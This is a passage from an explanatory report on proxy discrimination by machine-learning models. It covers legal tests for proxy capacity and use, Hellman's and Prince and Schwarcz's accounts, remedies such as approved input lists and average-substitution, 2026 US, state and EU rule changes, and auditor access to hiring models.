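In Europe, direct discrimination doesn't require intent, and employers or lenders generally can't justify it by pointing to a business need. But a claimant must connect the decision to a protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues propose a two-step test for what they consider the clearest kind of case. The claimant first shows proxy capacity, meaning that the model contains a criterion with an "inextricable link" to the attribute. The second step is to show proxy use, meaning that this criterion significantly influenced the decision to the claimant's disadvantage.

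An inextricable link requires much more than a correlation. Under British case law, everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected attribute, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. In one case, a council let people use its swimming pool for free once they reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. This was direct discrimination because everyone the criterion disadvantaged was a man.

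The EU's Court of Justice has sometimes accepted a looser link. It held that banning large, conspicuous signs of religious, political or philosophical belief at work could be direct discrimination, even though some people wear such signs for political reasons. But it refused to presume someone's ethnic origin from their country of birth. Weerts and colleagues think that in each successful case, the criterion would not have applied to the claimant in the same way but for the attribute.

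Good statistics might therefore not be enough to establish capacity in court. In the Adult data, "husband" would almost certainly qualify as a proxy for sex, because the word itself refers to a man. A country of birth might not qualify as a proxy for race even if everyone from that country in the data belonged to one racial group. A probe's AUC is even weaker evidence because it doesn't show whether a criterion singles out one group. The distributional proxy test is closer to what courts want because it looks for the most revealing value of an input.

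For the second step, the attribute must be more than part of the background. Weerts and colleagues imagine a woman who works at a women-only gym and is fired for stealing from a bag in the changing room. Her sex is part of the background, since she had access to the room only because of it, but her employer fired her for the theft. If a model made the decision, a claimant could check the proxy's influence with a paired-input test.

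| What the claimant wants to show | Evidence that could help | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal outcomes | Selection rates for each group and position | Enough applicants to rule out chance |
| Capacity | Tables of counts, or a classifier that predicts the attribute | A reason for the link that a court would accept |
| Use | Paired-input tests, or erasing the attribute inside the model | Proof that the change affected nothing else relevant |

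Chest X-rays would be difficult at both steps. A network can recover race from them very accurately, but nobody can say what cue it uses. Courts have also yet to decide how complicated a combination of inputs they would accept as a proxy. Erasing race from a diagnostic model's activations might show that its diagnoses depend on race-related information, even if nobody can name the cue. But the erasure might also remove signs of disease, and the hospital could argue that this was why the diagnoses changed.

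A model may still discriminate unlawfully even if such a case isn't proved. Weerts and colleagues point out that European courts also recognize direct discrimination when a protected attribute consciously or unconsciously influences a person's judgement. There is no clear test for applying that idea to software.

### When a proxy should count as the attribute

Requiring a very close link avoids a problem with broader definitions. Almost every useful input correlates with some protected attribute, so if the law treated all of those inputs as proxies, a lender would have little left to base its decisions on.

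Hellman proposes asking when the law should treat the use of an input as if it were use of the protected attribute itself. A use treated this way would need a much stronger justification, though it would not always be wrong. When the law should do this depends on what discrimination is and why the law protects some attributes and not others, and people disagree about both.

A manager who sincerely rejects racial discrimination may still unconsciously rate a Black candidate lower because of the candidate's race. The manager has discriminated on grounds of race if discrimination depends on what caused the decision, but not if it depends on the reasons people recognize for their own actions. A machine-learning model has no reasons of its own, so on the second view it would almost never discriminate by proxy unless someone had told it to.

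Hellman prefers the causal view, and thinks that attributes such as race are protected because treating people differently based on these attributes is especially likely to be demeaning. On this account, an input should count as a proxy for race only if race is among its causes and using the input conveys a similar message to using race itself. Rejecting graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, conveys much the same message as rejecting women. Postcodes are a harder case, but redlining has given them racial associations. Hellman would not count a university's preference for students whose parents lack degrees as a proxy for race, even if the university adopted it to admit more Black and Latino students.

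This answers the objection about correlation but doesn't work well for hidden proxies. A faint pattern of brightness in an X-ray has no social meaning, so a decision based on it might not demean anyone in Hellman's sense, even if the pattern identified race almost perfectly. One could reply that the decision takes on a social meaning once people learn what the pattern reveals. In that case, whether the law should treat a proxy as discriminatory would depend partly on whether anyone had found it.

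Prince and Schwarcz's definition avoids this problem because it concerns only why an input predicts the target. But Hellman points out that the definition can miss ordinary redlining. Postcodes also indicate wealth and income, so they would still help predict repayment after a lender controlled for race.

### Five remedies

Prince and Schwarcz suggest five ways to limit proxy discrimination that don't require identifying every proxy. The strictest is to let companies use only inputs that the law has approved. The Affordable Care Act lets American health insurers vary premiums only by family size, location, age and smoking. California limits car insurers to driving record, mileage, years of experience and any other factors its insurance commissioner adopts. These lists give a model little to build proxies from, but they remove most of the benefit of using machine learning. Some health insurers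 responded by aiming their marketing at healthier customers. An approved list also does little for image models, since a hospital that approves chest X-rays as an input lets the model use any information in them.

Companies could instead give their models more data about the true causes of an outcome. This helps with indirect proxies, but it may strengthen causal and opaque ones, and applicants lose some privacy.

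A third remedy is to publish how decisions affect different groups, as American mortgage lenders already have to do. These data can show a disparity without showing whether a proxy caused it, but comparing similar organizations can narrow down the explanation. Prince and Schwarcz imagine two similar employers, one that pays for its staff's health insurance and one whose staff buy their own. If the first hires noticeably fewer people who have had genetic tests than the second, its model may be using a proxy for expected medical costs.

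The most precise remedy is a statistical method that the economists Pope and Sydnor described in 2011. The company trains its model with the protected attribute included, so other inputs no longer gain influence by acting as proxies for it. When making predictions, the company sets that attribute to the population average for everyone.

In the earlier life-insurance example, a tenth of customers carried a variant that raised the claim rate from 10% to 30%, and membership of the Facebook group made no further difference. The fitted model is therefore

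predicted claim rate = 0.10 + 0 × membership + 0.20 × variant.

Setting the variant to its average of 0.1 gives every customer a prediction of 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.12, or 12%. Leaving out the variant gave 20% for members of the group and 11.6% for everyone else.

The method requires data that many companies don't have or aren't allowed to collect. If the insurer's genetic records contained errors, membership would regain some influence, because it would carry information about the true variant that the records lacked. Neural networks are harder to correct than this formula, because they can combine the attribute with other inputs in ways that substituting an average doesn't undo. Prince and Schwarcz also expect legal challenges to any rule that requires companies to include race in a model, even temporarily.

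Their last proposal is to make companies give a plausible causal explanation for the inputs that matter most. A life insurer that analyses photographs could explain that stained teeth might predict an earlier death because they suggest smoking, but it would struggle to explain why hairstyle might. New York's insurance regulator introduced a requirement of this kind in 2019 for life insurers that use outside data.

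Prince and Schwarcz go too far when they claim that an input with a causal link to the outcome can't also be a proxy. Smoking causes early deaths, but if men smoke more than women, it also carries information about sex, and a model could use it both for its effect on health and as a proxy for sex. People are also good at inventing plausible explanations. The requirement would at least expose inputs that nobody can explain, if someone can first say what those inputs are.

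### The rules in late 2026

American federal agencies moved away from disparate impact in 2026. In April, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule on consumer credit, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on July 21. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the rule expressly eliminates the "effects test", another name for disparate impact. The bureau had already begun to focus on direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

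Lenders still have reasons to check for unequal outcomes. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that disparate-impact liability remains under the Fair Housing Act, and advises lenders to look for disparate treatment and proxy discrimination. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* reports that opponents have also asked a federal court to overturn the CFPB's rule.

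In June, the Justice Department concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's (EEOC) guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. The EEOC enforces Title VII, the main federal employment discrimination law. Under the department's opinion, claimants must show that a specific hiring practice directly caused the unequal outcomes, and must identify an alternative that would work equally well with less disparity. The employer need only show that its practice is reasonable, is useful or serves a valid business purpose. Claimants would not have to find a proxy, but it is unclear whether an entire model would count as a specific practice.

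The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Title VII itself has not changed, and the law firm Ogletree notes that private claimants and state agencies can still use it to challenge disparate impact. The change in federal policy therefore leaves more of these challenges to them, and they may find it harder to get a company's data. It also focuses federal enforcement more on intentional discrimination, which hidden proxies do not involve.

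Some state and local rules still address effects. A 2021 Colorado law covers insurers that use outside consumer data or models built on it. An insurer breaks the law if the data correlates with membership in a protected group and leads to worse outcomes for that group than the underlying insurance costs justify. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its guidance lets a vendor supply data pooled from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues warn that the guidance doesn't address the difference between pooled results and results for each position, so a tool like the one they studied could pass the audit.

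The EU's AI Act classifies hiring systems as high-risk and will require their developers to examine training data for possible bias. The high-risk rules were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). European discrimination law applies in the meantime. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, has warned in its AI guidance that removing protected attributes from a model's inputs is unlikely to be enough, because other inputs can act as proxies.

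### What access an auditor can demand

These rules give outside researchers no general right to inspect a model. A claimant in an American lawsuit can ask the court to order disclosure, though the company may object that the model is a trade secret. The AI Act will let regulators examine the documentation and training data of high-risk systems, and the source code if other checks are not enough.

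Pymetrics agreed to provide the data that Bommasani and colleagues studied. The contract did not let the company edit or veto the research, but it required the researchers to keep company information confidential and ended their access in December 2025.

The researchers were able to study how the models behaved without having copies of them. At their request, pymetrics ran data from 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models and returned usable results for 939 people. Each of them would have received a recommendation from at least 52 models, even the people pymetrics had rejected for every position they applied for. An auditor could run paired-input tests under the same arrangement if the vendor agreed to score altered inputs. Probes and concept erasure would also require access to the model's activations.
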